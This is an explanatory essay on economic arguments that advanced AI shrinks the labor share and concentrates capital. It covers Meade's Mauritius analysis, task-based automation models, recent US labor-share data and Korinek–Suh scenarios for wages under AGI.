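# Economic arguments that advanced AI concentrates capital and shrinks the labor share

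## What James Meade warned about automation in 1964

Several economists argue that advanced AI will shift income from workers to owners of capital, and that ownership of capital will itself become more concentrated. In their account, as machines take over workers' tasks, a smaller share of total income goes to wages. Wages may fall outright as machines become able to do nearly everything people can. Where most income comes from ownership, wealth can keep growing more unequal as long as some owners save more or earn higher returns than others. Economists dispute each of these claims, and a person can accept that automation shrinks workers' share of income while doubting that wages will collapse.

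In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade complained that most talk about automation was about leisure, and what people would do once an hour or two of work a day was enough. He thought the harder question was what they would do if an hour of work yielded an enormous amount and "practically the whole of the output" went to a handful of owners. Trammell takes up the same question for AI in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality once machines can do every task that production needs. Unless governments tax capital steeply and worldwide, Trammell expects nearly everything to end up with whoever is richest when machines become a true substitute for labor, or with their heirs.

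Meade switched to economics as a student at Oxford, convinced that the mass unemployment of the interwar years could be cured. He later taught at the London School of Economics and at Cambridge, and shared the 1977 Nobel prize for work on international economic policy. Atkinson and Weale (2000), in *James Edward Meade*, write that he thought a working market was essential to any economy but was equally aware of the problems markets cause when governments leave them alone. His account of automation depends on both views.

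### Labor, capital and the marginal worker

The labor share is the fraction of total income that pays for work. The rest is the capital share, which here includes profits, rents and interest. Capital, which Meade calls property, means everything productive that someone can own other than labor, such as machines, buildings, land and computing hardware.

The labor share has recently moved differently in different countries. In Britain it rose from 53.8 percent in 1996 to 59.5 percent in 2023, according to the national statistics office, ONS (2024), which lists minimum wages, a tight labor market and a shift toward services among the likely reasons. In the United States it was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics, BLS (2026), began its series in 1947, and FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a further fall in the third quarter.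 The two agencies measure different things, so their levels cannot be compared, but the opposite directions suggest that technology is only one of the causes.

To see how automation could lower the labor share, one has to distinguish two measures of what workers produce. The average product of labor is total output divided by the number of workers. The marginal product of labor is the extra output from adding a little more labor to the same land and machines. In a competitive market the wage settles at the marginal product, because a firm goes on hiring as long as one more worker brings in more than he or she costs. It follows that

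labor share = (wage × workers) / output = marginal product / average product.

Suppose an economy of 100 workers makes 1,000 loaves a day, an average product of 10 loaves per worker. If one more worker would add 6 loaves, the wage is 6 loaves, and workers receive 600 of the 1,000. If better ovens then double output to 2,000 loaves but one more worker would still add only 6, the wage stays the same. The labor share falls from 60 to 30 percent, and the owners' income rises from 400 loaves to 1,400.

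How much an extra worker adds depends on how well machines can stand in for people. Trammell explains this with hammers. People have two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. As hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less, while hands, now scarcer, earn more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily hammers can replace hands. If hammers per pair of hands increase by 1 percent, the wage rises by about 1/σ percent relative to what a hammer earns. At σ = 0.5, the relative wage rises by 2 percent, which more than offsets the extra hammers, so the labor share rises. At σ = 2, it rises by only half a percent, so the capital share rises instead. Economists call capital and labor gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1, and a hammer that needed no hand to swing it would be a full substitute.

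The argument so far concerns adding more capital of a known kind. Automation also changes what machines can do, which can shift the marginal product of labor even if the amount of capital stays the same.

### The two jobs of a wage

Meade starts by observing that any price both shows users how scarce a thing is and gives its seller an income. A conflict between these two functions is tolerable for most goods, but it may not be for wages, because most people have little to sell except their labor.

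For efficiency, the wage should equal the marginal product of labor. If it is higher, employers turn away people who could have added to output, and they spend money on saving labor that is plentiful. But what a society has to share out depends on the average product, and Meade calls the gap between the two products "the very heart of our dilemma". Where the marginal product is low and the average product is high, most of the income goes to the owners of capital if the wage is set efficiently.

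Meade's example was Mauritius, then a British colony, where he had led a survey mission in 1959 and 1960. Sugar made up 99 percent of the island's exports and 40 to 50 percent of its output. A small group of estate owners, mostly of French origin, owned the big factories and most of the best land. Their workers were comparatively poor and mostly of Indian origin. After malaria was eliminated in 1946–7, the death rate fell but the birth rate did not, and the population began to grow by 3 percent a year. Meade estimated that the workforce would grow by half in fifteen years.

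Because the island had so much labor and so little land and capital, the textbook answer was a low wage. The cost of labor determined whether estates weeded their cane by hand or with imported herbicides, and whether sugar traveled to the ships in bags on men's backs or through an expensive new system of special trucks and silos. Yet between 1956 and 1959, sugar industry wages rose by some 45 percent while the cost of living stood still, as unions sought a share of the estates' profits. Meade understood why they did it, but still thought that the best use of the island's resources required a very low wage.

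Meade then considered an extreme case, a country so crowded that, with everyone at work, one more worker would add nothing to output. The efficient wage would be zero. At that wage, national income is as large as it can be, and all of it goes to owners. If wages rise enough to give workers a decent part of the product, some of them lose their jobs, foreign investors stay away, and the profits that would have paid for new factories disappear.

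Subramanian's *Mauritius* (2001), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes Meade's gloomy forecast for the island as famously wrong. The economy grew by 5.9 percent a year between 1973 and 1999, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.5 in 1962 to 0.37 in 1986–87. Much of the growth came from an export zone whose factories employed a disproportionate number of women, for whom the legal minimum wage was lower. Neveling's *Genealogies of a miracle* disputes the portrayal of Meade as a mistaken prophet. The island carried out many of his mission's recommendations during the 1960s, and Meade himself helped an early export firm, which made parts for Swiss watches, get its permits from London. His 1964 book already argued that Mauritius had to build up manufacturing for export and that cheap labor would at first be its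 one advantage. The island's success therefore counts against his pessimism about one country more than against his reasoning about wages. Mauritius avoided the outcome he feared by putting unemployed people to work in factories, which is possible only while factories need workers.

Meade thought a rich country could face the same dilemma in a milder form. New machines and better training normally raise output per head, and wages rise with it. Automation, which he took to be rapid technical progress with a strong bias toward saving labor, could break that link. If, in some year, newly installed machines need 60,000 workers while the scrapping of old ones releases 80,000 and the labor force grows by 20,000, then 40,000 people must find work elsewhere. They would have to work on machines that firms had considered obsolete or in jobs that need no machines, such as domestic service, and the real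 wage may have to fall before anyone hires them. Even if the real wage doesn't fall, the labor share shrinks when output per head grows faster than the marginal product of labor.

Meade called it "possible, though not certain" that automation would worsen the problem. He was just as careful about the details, suggesting, for instance, that automation might lower the elasticity of substitution because an automated machine may need a fixed number of attendants whatever they are paid.

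### How much the richest would receive

A smaller labor share makes people's incomes more unequal only if ownership is more unequal than pay. In Britain it was, by a wide margin. In 1960 the wealthiest 5 percent owned 75 percent of personal wealth, and because large fortunes earned higher yields than small ones, the 5 percent with the most property income received 92 percent of all such income in 1959. Meade connected ownership to total income with a simple formula:

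i = p(1 − q) + lq

Here q is the proportion of all personal income that comes from work, and 1 − q is the proportion that comes from property. For any group, such as the richest 5 percent, p is its share of all property income, l its share of all earnings, and i its share of total income. i is a weighted average of p and l, and automation affects it by changing the weights.

For the richest 5 percent in 1959, p was 66 percent and l was 17 percent. (This p is lower than 92 percent because the group consists of those with the highest total incomes, some of whom had large salaries and modest wealth.) Meade put q at roughly 85 percent, which gives

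i = 0.66 × 0.15 + 0.17 × 0.85 ≈ 0.24.

The group received 24 percent of personal income. If automation lowered q to 75 percent, with everything else unchanged, it would receive 29 percent. Meade's calculations stop there, but extending his formula to q = 0, where nobody earns anything from work, gives 66 percent, which is the group's share of property income.

| Group, by total income | p | l | i at q = 95% | i at q = 85% | i at q = 75% | i at q = 0 (extension) |
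|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 47% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 47% |
| Richest 5% | 66% | 17% | 19% | 24% | 29% | 66% |
| Richest 10% | 73% | 27% | 29% | 34% | 38% | 73% |

Each ten-point drop in q therefore adds about five points to the share of the richest 5 percent, which is one-tenth of the difference between p and l. That change is noticeable but not drastic, and only a very large fall in q would produce the society Meade feared.

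The calculation holds p and l fixed, but both would change. If earnings disappeared, well-paid people without much wealth would drop out of the richest 5 percent and owners would take their places. On the 1959 figures, the group would then receive closer to 92 percent than to 66. Ownership can change too, and Meade had a separate equation for how fortunes grow. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) cite Meade for the argument that a larger capital share raises inequality because capital income is more unequal than labor income. They find this effect small compared with the changes in ownership that automation causes in their model. But they were studying the moderate decline in the American labor share since 1980. If q fell all the way to 0, the change in weights alone would add some 42 points.

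Meade's q also differs from the official labor share, so one cannot put 59.5 percent into the formula in its place. Meade measured personal incomes, which include interest on the national debt, though it is not a cost of production, and exclude the profits of nationalized industries, which go to the state. He also used income after depreciation and counted the income of farmers and other self-employed people as earnings, whereas the ONS uses income before depreciation in its main measure and assigns part of self-employment income to capital. Even as a measure of personal incomes, q was a rough estimate. Property income was under 8 percent of personal income in tax returns, and Meade raised this to about 16 percent by adding items the returns missed, such as profits that companies had not paid out.

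Meade was more troubled by leaving out education. A surgeon's salary is partly a return on years of expensive training, which is a kind of capital, but the formula counts the whole salary as earnings. According to figures Meade took from the economist Theodore Schultz, education made up 40 percent of physical and educational capital combined in the United States in 1957. Public schooling had spread this capital far more widely than land or shares, so a table that included it would have shown a stronger movement toward equality over the preceding half century. Meade left it out because he could not rearrange the figures to include it and because people cannot sell their education.

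### The society Meade feared

Meade warned that if automation did lower q drastically, Britain would become "a wealthy edition of Mauritius". The automated industries would be enormously profitable and would need few people. Everyone else would compete for the remaining work, which would push wages down, and much of that work would be personal service for the very rich, as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. Meade called this the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise and found it hideous. He assumed throughout that governments would keep total spending high enough for full employment, so the poor in his scenario have jobs but no claim on the output of the machines.

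Meade considered four responses. A Trade Union State would enforce a minimum real wage, a Welfare State would tax the rich to support the poor, a Property-Owning Democracy would spread private wealth widely, and a Socialist State would own property itself and could pay the profits out to every citizen. He wanted to add a mixture of wider private ownership and state ownership to the existing welfare system. He thought taxes and benefits alone were not enough, because unequal property means unequal power and status even when incomes are equal. A person with a fortune can refuse an employer's terms or defy an official and live on capital for a while, but a person without one must keep earning a wage or keep qualifying for public support.

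## How partial automation changes labor's share of income

Unlike Meade, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model which work machines take over. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, explains the labor share mainly by which tasks people still do. Their task model has become the usual way to think about partial automation.

### Who does which task

In the model, making anything requires many tasks. An insurer has to sell policies, inspect damage, check claims and pay them out. Where the technology exists, either labor or capital can do a task, and the firm gives it to whichever is cheaper. A machine gets the task when

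R / q_K < w / q_L

Here w is the hourly wage, R is the cost of renting a machine for an hour, and q_L and q_K are the amounts of the task that a worker and a machine complete in an hour. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks three claims in that time, each check costs $10, and software that does it for $4 will replace the clerk on that task. For most tasks in history, q_K was zero because no machine could do them. Automation is an invention that raises q_K enough to make the machine cheaper than the worker for a given amount of the task.

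The demand for labor then changes in two opposite ways. The clerks no longer check claims, and their pay for that work goes to whoever owns the software, which is called the displacement effect. But insurance becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and demand rises for the people who do the remaining tasks. The size of this productivity effect depends on how much money the machines save. Either effect can be larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied the United States between 1993 and 2007 and concluded that each new industrial robot replaced 3.3 jobs, as reported by the World Economic Forum (2020).

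New tasks also help labor. Mechanization moved workers off farms, but factories and offices created new kinds of work, and people did most of it because they were better at it than any machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. It raises the labor share directly, whereas the productivity effect mostly raises wages and output together. The reinstatement effect has been large over long periods. Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that most Americans now work in kinds of jobs that appeared after 1940.

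Ordinary capital accumulation doesn't take tasks away from workers. If the insurer buys more of the computers it already has, for tasks it has already automated, no clerk loses any work. The clerks' remaining tasks become scarcer relative to the computers, so the marginal product of labor rises. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, so it can lower the marginal product of labor even as total output grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore object to the older practice of modeling technology as making workers or machines better at what they already do. In those models, progress rarely hurts wages.

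### When the share falls and wages rise

The simplest case is an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, where buyers spend a fixed fraction of their money on each task whatever its price. Suppose production needs 100 equally important tasks and people do 60 of them. The labor share is then 60 percent, and the wage is 60 percent of output per worker. Doubling capital without changing who does which tasks raises both output and the wage by 32 percent, so the labor share stays at 60 percent.

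Suppose machines take over 10 of the 60 tasks, so the labor share drops to 50 percent. Workers now receive half of the new output instead of 60 percent of the old, so the wage rises only if output grows by more than 20 percent. If output grows by 30 percent, the wage rises by about 8 percent, even though the labor share has fallen by 10 percentage points. If output grows by 5 percent, the wage falls by 12.5 percent.

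Output growth depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers and on how much capital is available to put into them. The table shows this growth for the same ten tasks. The savings are calculated by comparing the machines' cost with the workers' cost before automation.

| Cost saved on the ten tasks | Change in wage if the capital stock is fixed | Change in wage if capital is plentiful at the old return |
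|---|---|---|
| 35% | −15% | +9% |
| 50% | −12.5% | +15% |
| 90% | +3% | +58% |

If the capital stock is fixed, machines for the ten newly automated tasks have to be taken from the forty older ones. Capital becomes expensive, and its owners take most of the gain. The machines must save about 87 percent of the cost before workers break even. In the last column, investors supply as much capital as firms want without asking for a higher return, so the whole saving goes to wages. At a saving of 50 percent, this requires the capital stock to grow by 72 percent.

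In both columns, workers do worst when machines are barely cheaper than they are. A machine that saves little money displaces as many people as one that saves a lot on the same tasks, but it leaves much less extra income to spend on everyone else's work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. They worry as much that present-day automation raises productivity too little as that there is too much of it.

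Acemoglu and Restrepo also think that societies can choose a different mix of inventions. Developers can use AI to replace a school's office staff, or to let its teachers give each pupil different lessons, which would create new work for people. Markets partly correct themselves, because when automation makes labor cheaper, inventing new uses for labor becomes more profitable. But in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020) they argued that incentives favor automation, partly because the United States taxes equipment and software more lightly than wages. Their argument depends on there being tasks that people can do better or more cheaply than machines, so it would lose its force under full automation.

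### American labor demand since 1947

To measure each effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo broke down the growth of the total American wage bill, relative to population, for about sixty industries. They first separated out the growth of output per person, which is the productivity effect, and the shift of activity between industries with high and low labor shares. Then they looked at changes in the labor share within each industry. They estimated how much of each change came from wages changing relative to capital costs, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, and attributed the remainder to changes in tasks. They counted a negative remainder over a five-year window as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement.

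| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the four decades before 1987, automation took away work about as fast as new tasks created it. After 1987, automation displaced labor twice as fast as new tasks reinstated it, and over thirty years the difference lowered the demand for labor by about 10 percent. Slower productivity growth had an even larger effect, accounting for almost three-quarters of the slowdown in wage bill growth, which fits the complaint about so-so technologies.

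The method calculates displacement as a remainder, so a fall in an industry's labor share counts as lost tasks even if it happened because firms gained the power to raise prices or moved labor-intensive stages abroad. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their estimates against other data and found more displacement in industries that had installed robots or had employed many people in routine jobs, and more reinstatement where new occupations had appeared. This evidence makes it credible that automation explains part of the remainder, but does not show that it explains all of it. Both displacement and reinstatement may also be larger than the table suggests, because an industry that automates and creates new tasks within the same five years shows only the net result.

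In a later paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), the two economists compared 500 groups of workers defined by education, age, sex and other traits. The wages of groups that had specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries fell relative to those of other groups, and this relative decline accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Automation thus redistributed income among workers as well as from workers to owners.

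### The record low of 2026

The decomposition ends in 2017, and the American labor share has fallen further since. The BLS series, which covers nonfarm businesses, was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. It had fallen to a record low of 53.8 percent by the end of 2025 and then dropped to 52.8 percent. Another measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it is below half. This measure is lower than the BLS series mostly because it counts none of the income of the self-employed as pay for work.

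Most of the decline in labor's share of income happened too early for AI to have caused it. Scheid (2026) puts the share at an average of 62.4 percent in the 1980s and about 55 percent in early 2025. About nine of the eleven points of decline since 2000 had occurred by then. The share has since fallen steeply, by more than two points, and Scheid credits AI with part of the productivity growth behind that drop. In an interview for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, instead attributed the productivity growth to a decade of older automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic and capital spending.

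The small amount of work that AI does also supports Daco's view. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI performed or assisted with about 1.4 percent of labor's tasks in mid-2026. Even if AI had replaced people in all of them, moving the pay for those tasks to capital would have lowered the labor share by less than one percentage point.

AI could still depress wages before it automates much work. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centers is crowding out investment in housing and factories. A given amount of capital employs far fewer people in a data center than in a factory, so this shift reduces the demand for labor. The effect doesn't depend on AI automating tasks, and it would fade if the data center construction boom faded.

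Market power is one of several rival explanations for the longer decline. If firms raise their prices by 10 percent relative to their costs, a labor share of 60 percent falls to about 54.5 percent without any change in technology, because the extra profit counts as capital income. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, in *The Rise of Market Power* (2020), estimated that the average American markup over marginal cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. In a more benign version, Autor and several co-authors argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that sales have moved to very productive companies that need few workers for each dollar of revenue. Technology may have caused that shift too, so the explanations overlap. Others, including GDN Online, blame weaker unions and the relocation of factories abroad.

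Some of the decline may also come from the way statisticians measure it. Nobody observes how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work and how much is profit, and in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin traced about a third of the fall in the official figure to the treatment of the self-employed. American statisticians also now count software and research as investment, which adds to measured output and capital income but not to wages. In 2020, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng attributed the whole decline to this change. Companies have invested more in software, though, and someone owns it, so the change is more than relabeling. Matthew Rognlie's point that much of the capital share's rise came from housing matters less here, because the BLS series leaves out owner-occupied homes.

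There is little evidence on the effect of AI specifically. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a 2025 study of European regions by Minniti, Prettner and Venturini. Using data going back to 2000, Minniti and co-authors estimated that each doubling of a region's AI innovation reduces its labor share by 0.5 to 1.6 percent, which is less than one percentage point on an average share of 52 percent. Most of those years came before generative AI, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of systems that can do office work unaided.

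### Three scenarios for 2030

In a September 2026 paper published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues use the task model to study what such systems might do. They divide workers into two groups. The first consists of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who make up 62 percent of employment, and AI can take over some of their tasks. The second is everyone else, from electricians to cooks, who keep all their tasks. Displaced workers from the first group look for jobs in the second, and many are unemployed for a while because switching occupations is slow.

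A scenario consists mainly of assumptions about how much work AI does, how much it lowers costs, how often it replaces a worker rather than assisting one, and how many new tasks appear. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks are gross complements.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labor's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
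| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, AI is involved in 12 percent of tasks and replaces workers in three-quarters of these, or 9 percent of all tasks. New tasks make up for a quarter of that loss, which leaves labor with 6.75 percent less of the work. But the automated tasks become cheap, and because tasks are complements, people spend a larger share of their money on the ones that still need a human. This raises labor's share by about 2 percent. Firms also compete for capital to run the new systems, which raises its price and the share of spending that goes to it, and this lowers labor's share by another 1.5 percent. Overall, the labor share falls by roughly 6 percent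 of its starting value, from 60 to about 56 percent of income.

The price of capital also determines how the gain in productivity is split between workers, as higher wages, and owners, as a higher return, as in the ten-task example. With a starting labor share of 60 percent, each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital lowers the wage by two-thirds of a percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in that price, which is half the long-run response in the work of Moll, Rachel and Restrepo. Korinek and colleagues chose a larger response than five years of ordinary saving would provide, on the grounds that investors all over the world finance computing hardware and that it takes only a year or two to build.

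Nobody has measured for AI how much the supply of capital grows when its price rises, and in the extreme scenario the average wage depends heavily on this response. If capital grows by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its price, the average wage ends up 9 percent lower than without AI. If capital is available without limit at the old return, the wage is 30 percent higher. Labor's share of income falls in both cases, to 41 percent in the first and 49 percent in the second, so a plentiful supply of capital can raise wages without restoring labor's share.

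Under the standard assumption, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Output is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, so workers as a whole receive almost exactly the same income as they would have without it (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). The entire gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, and nearly 18 percent of them are unemployed, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher.

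The three scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues assign them no probabilities. Their starting labor share of 60 percent is a conventional value, not the BLS figure, so only the size of the fall can be applied to the official data. They also assume competitive markets throughout. If a few AI companies could charge far more than their costs, the labor share would fall further than the table shows.

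The large raise for electricians and cooks also depends on the assumption that robotics does not advance rapidly. This is largely why Korinek and colleagues do not run the model past 2030.

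## What happens to wages as machines approach every human task

Even in the extreme scenario for 2030, people still do most of the work, and the average wage rises because their remaining tasks become more valuable. Full automation would leave them none, and Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains why that matters by looking at which inputs an economy can make more of.

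Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and labor was reproducible, so when output rose, the population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to live on. After industrialization, machines multiplied much faster than people, so labor became scarce and wages rose about twentyfold along with output. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human task, would make labor reproducible again if it came with capable robots, because a firm that needed another worker could build one. Korinek writes this as a change in the production function from A·F(K, L) to A·F(K, L + M), where A is technology, K is traditional capital, L is human labor and M is machines that can do whatever a person does. Because L and M are added together, each new machine competes with people exactly as another worker would.

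Some economists reply that people will always gain from trading with machines because they will always have a comparative advantage in something. Korinek agrees that such trade would benefit both sides, but comparative advantage doesn't determine how much people earn for their work. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some uses, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

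Wages could fall without making anyone poorer. If output grows quickly, a small part of the increase is enough to compensate workers and leave everyone better off, but this doesn't happen automatically in a market. Without compensation, the gains go to the owners of whatever remains scarce. Korinek suggests this could include land, energy, raw materials, and the patents and copyrights that make ideas artificially scarce. Advanced chips are also scarce, but only until factories make more of them.

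Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that everyone could also gain at an earlier stage, when AI replaces only some workers. In their model, those workers' wages fall. Wages grow in line with output for people whom AI helps but doesn't replace, such as nurses, and faster than output for the engineers who build AI. Transfers could therefore make every worker better off. If a single company controls AI, however, its early profits are smaller than the displaced workers' losses, so taxing those profits could not fully compensate them. Because people make the AI and nobody owns any other capital, labor is the model's only original input, and income can move from workers to owners only as monopoly profit.

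### The threshold where labor stops being scarce

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages up to full automation. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which it suggests measuring by how much computing a machine needs for each task. Walking over rough ground ranks far above adding up a spreadsheet, even though people find it easy. As computing improves, an automation frontier moves up the ranking. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below the frontier.

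In this argument, the small tasks that make up all work never change. A new occupation, such as writing prompts for AI systems, only recombines existing tasks like deciding what one wants, reading a result and judging it. New kinds of work restored labor's share of income in the past, but here they can do so only if they include a task that machines still cannot do.

Let Φ be the proportion of tasks below the frontier. While Φ is small, the economy spreads its capital over a few tasks and its workers over many, so workers are scarce and earn more than machines. As Φ grows, workers crowd into fewer tasks. They lose their advantage when Φ reaches

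K / (K + L)

where one unit of capital does as much work as one unit of labor. Past this threshold there are more people than the human-only tasks can use. Some of them do the same work as machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, the same value as in the 2030 scenarios. Output below the threshold is then

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L).

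They choose A = 0.5, L = 1, K = 4.6 and an initial Φ of 60.8 percent, which gives a labor share of 66 percent. With this much capital, the threshold is 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent. The table shows what the formula gives as automation rises and the capital stock stays fixed.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
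| 75% | 2.71 | 0.92 | 34% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Output rises by 31 percent and the wage falls by 64 percent. The entire fall happens while people are still indispensable for almost a fifth of all tasks.

In reality the capital stock would grow, because automation raises the return on capital and encourages investment. More capital makes labor scarcer and raises the threshold. At the opposite extreme, investors would instantly supply any amount of capital that earned 14 percent a year, just enough in this calibration to cover depreciation and their impatience. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the capital stock would then be nineteen times its initial size and the wage more than nine times its initial level. Korinek and Suh prove that the actual path lies between these two extremes, so they describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.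 At full automation, the wage drops to 0.5 no matter how much people have saved.

### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race between automation and capital accumulation. Two of them draw on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Grow almost as fast as output |
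| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Growth rises to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst and recovery | Many tasks within a few years, then a slow advance | Grows throughout | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In the last scenario, automation at first outruns the supply of machines, so labor is suddenly abundant and wages collapse. Investors keep building machines, and after about nine years there is so much capital that labor for the remaining human tasks is scarce again and wages recover. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that full automation had arrived or that wages would stay low.

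The 18 percent growth rate follows from the parameters. Once machines can do everything, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Subtracting 10 percent for depreciation and 4 percent for impatience from this 50 percent leaves 36 percent, and dividing by 2, the value chosen for risk aversion, gives 18. At that growth rate, people save 56 percent of output, far more than any rich country saves today. The 18 percent figure is best treated as illustrative, and slower capital accumulation would make it easier for automation to outpace it.

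### How fast automation can go before wages suffer

Korinek and Suh work out what happens to wages in the long run if some human tasks always remain but their share of all tasks shrinks at a constant rate. With their parameter values, the long-run outcome changes when that rate reaches 9 percent a year and again at 18 percent.

As long as machines take over no more than 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output both grow at twice the rate of automation. At a rate of 1 percent, for example, wages grow by 2 percent a year, and the labor share settles at a level above zero. Faster automation is better for workers in this range because capital is plentiful and there are too few tasks it can be used for.

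When the rate of automation is between 9 and 18 percent, capital is the constraint. Output grows by 18 percent a year, and wages grow by twice the difference between 18 percent and the rate of automation. At a rate of 12 percent, wages grow by 2 × (18 − 12) = 12 percent a year. They double every six years, but the labor share halves about every twelve and tends to zero. The March 2024 text of the proposition mistakenly gives this limit as one. The proof in the appendix implies zero, because output permanently grows faster than wages.

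Above 18 percent, automation proceeds faster than capital can accumulate, and wages collapse to the return on a machine even though some tasks are never automated.

The labor share can thus vanish without wages collapsing, and workers can even grow rich as it does. This model cannot show whether people without capital would suffer, because a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, the household loses as a worker but gains more as an owner, so it ends up better off. In an extension with unequal skills, a shrinking group of the most capable workers earns ever higher wages while everyone else's wages match the return on a machine, but the extension still does not account for who owns the capital.

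### Land, minerals and better technology

Wages recover in the burst scenario only if investors keep adding capital. A further extension adds a fixed factor of production, such as land or minerals, whose owners receive 10 percent of income. Each additional machine then has less of this factor to work with, so it earns a lower return. Investors stop adding machines once the return falls to the 14 percent they require, so capital never becomes abundant enough to make labor scarce again.

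A fixed factor can turn a temporary wage loss into a lasting one, and slow automation no longer prevents it. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor has permanently lost its scarcity. The wage ends up equal to the return on capital, at 0.14 instead of 0.5.

Better technology can offset the fall in wages that occurs as labor loses its scarcity. After full automation the wage equals A, the economy-wide level of productivity, which the scenarios hold constant. But machines that can do every task can also do research, which could raise A and wages with it. When Korinek and Suh let automated research improve technology, output and wages eventually explode together, although the labor share still declines. They expect both effects to operate but do not combine them in one model, so their prediction that labor loses its scarcity is better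 founded than any particular figure for the final wage.

### The price of replacing a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats AGI as a recipe for turning computing into any kind of work. Every skill then has a price in computing, namely the amount a machine needs to do what one person does. Nobody will pay a worker more than that computing costs. The amount of computing keeps growing and output grows with it, while the number of people does not. In the long run, labor's share of income can be no larger than

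human computing / (human computing + machine computing)

where human computing is what it would take to replicate every worker.

Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. If replicating a person takes as much computing as a brain performs, replicating eight billion people would take roughly 10^26 to 10^28 operations per second. Machine capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match that, and the ceiling on the labor share would stay above one half until it did. Software that used less computing than a brain would lower the ceiling sooner. The physical limit Restrepo mentions, 10^54, is so far above human capacity that the share would eventually be close to zero, though that could take a long time.

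How workers experience the decline depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate a job only when doing so is profitable, so each profession's wages change gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and software is the obstacle, a single breakthrough can automate a profession's last human task, and its wages drop suddenly.

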